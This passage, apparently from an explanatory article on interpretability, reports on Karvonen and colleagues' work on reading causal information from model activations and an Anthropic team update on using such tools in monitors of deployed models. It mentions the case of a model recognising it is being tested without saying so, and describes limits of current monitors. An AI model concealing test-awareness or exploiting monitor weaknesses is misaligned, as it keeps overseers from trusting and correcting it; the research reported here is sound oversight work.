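Anyone who can run a model can test an edit directly, so no one needs these tools for the questions in this experiment. The tools matter more for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model recognised that it was being tested but didn't mention it. Karvonen and colleagues regard their result as a bad sign for such cases, but they allow that the activations may contain the causal information and that better tools could extract it.

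On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey described where these methods stand at Anthropic in "Interpretability team priorities update". The team has found it difficult to explain completely how a model works, but is making progress in translating internal activity into text. Some of the monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models are already based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. A monitor may have an easier task than Karvonen and colleagues' predictor, since it can raise an alarm when a worrying concept appears without identifying what caused it or what the model will do next.
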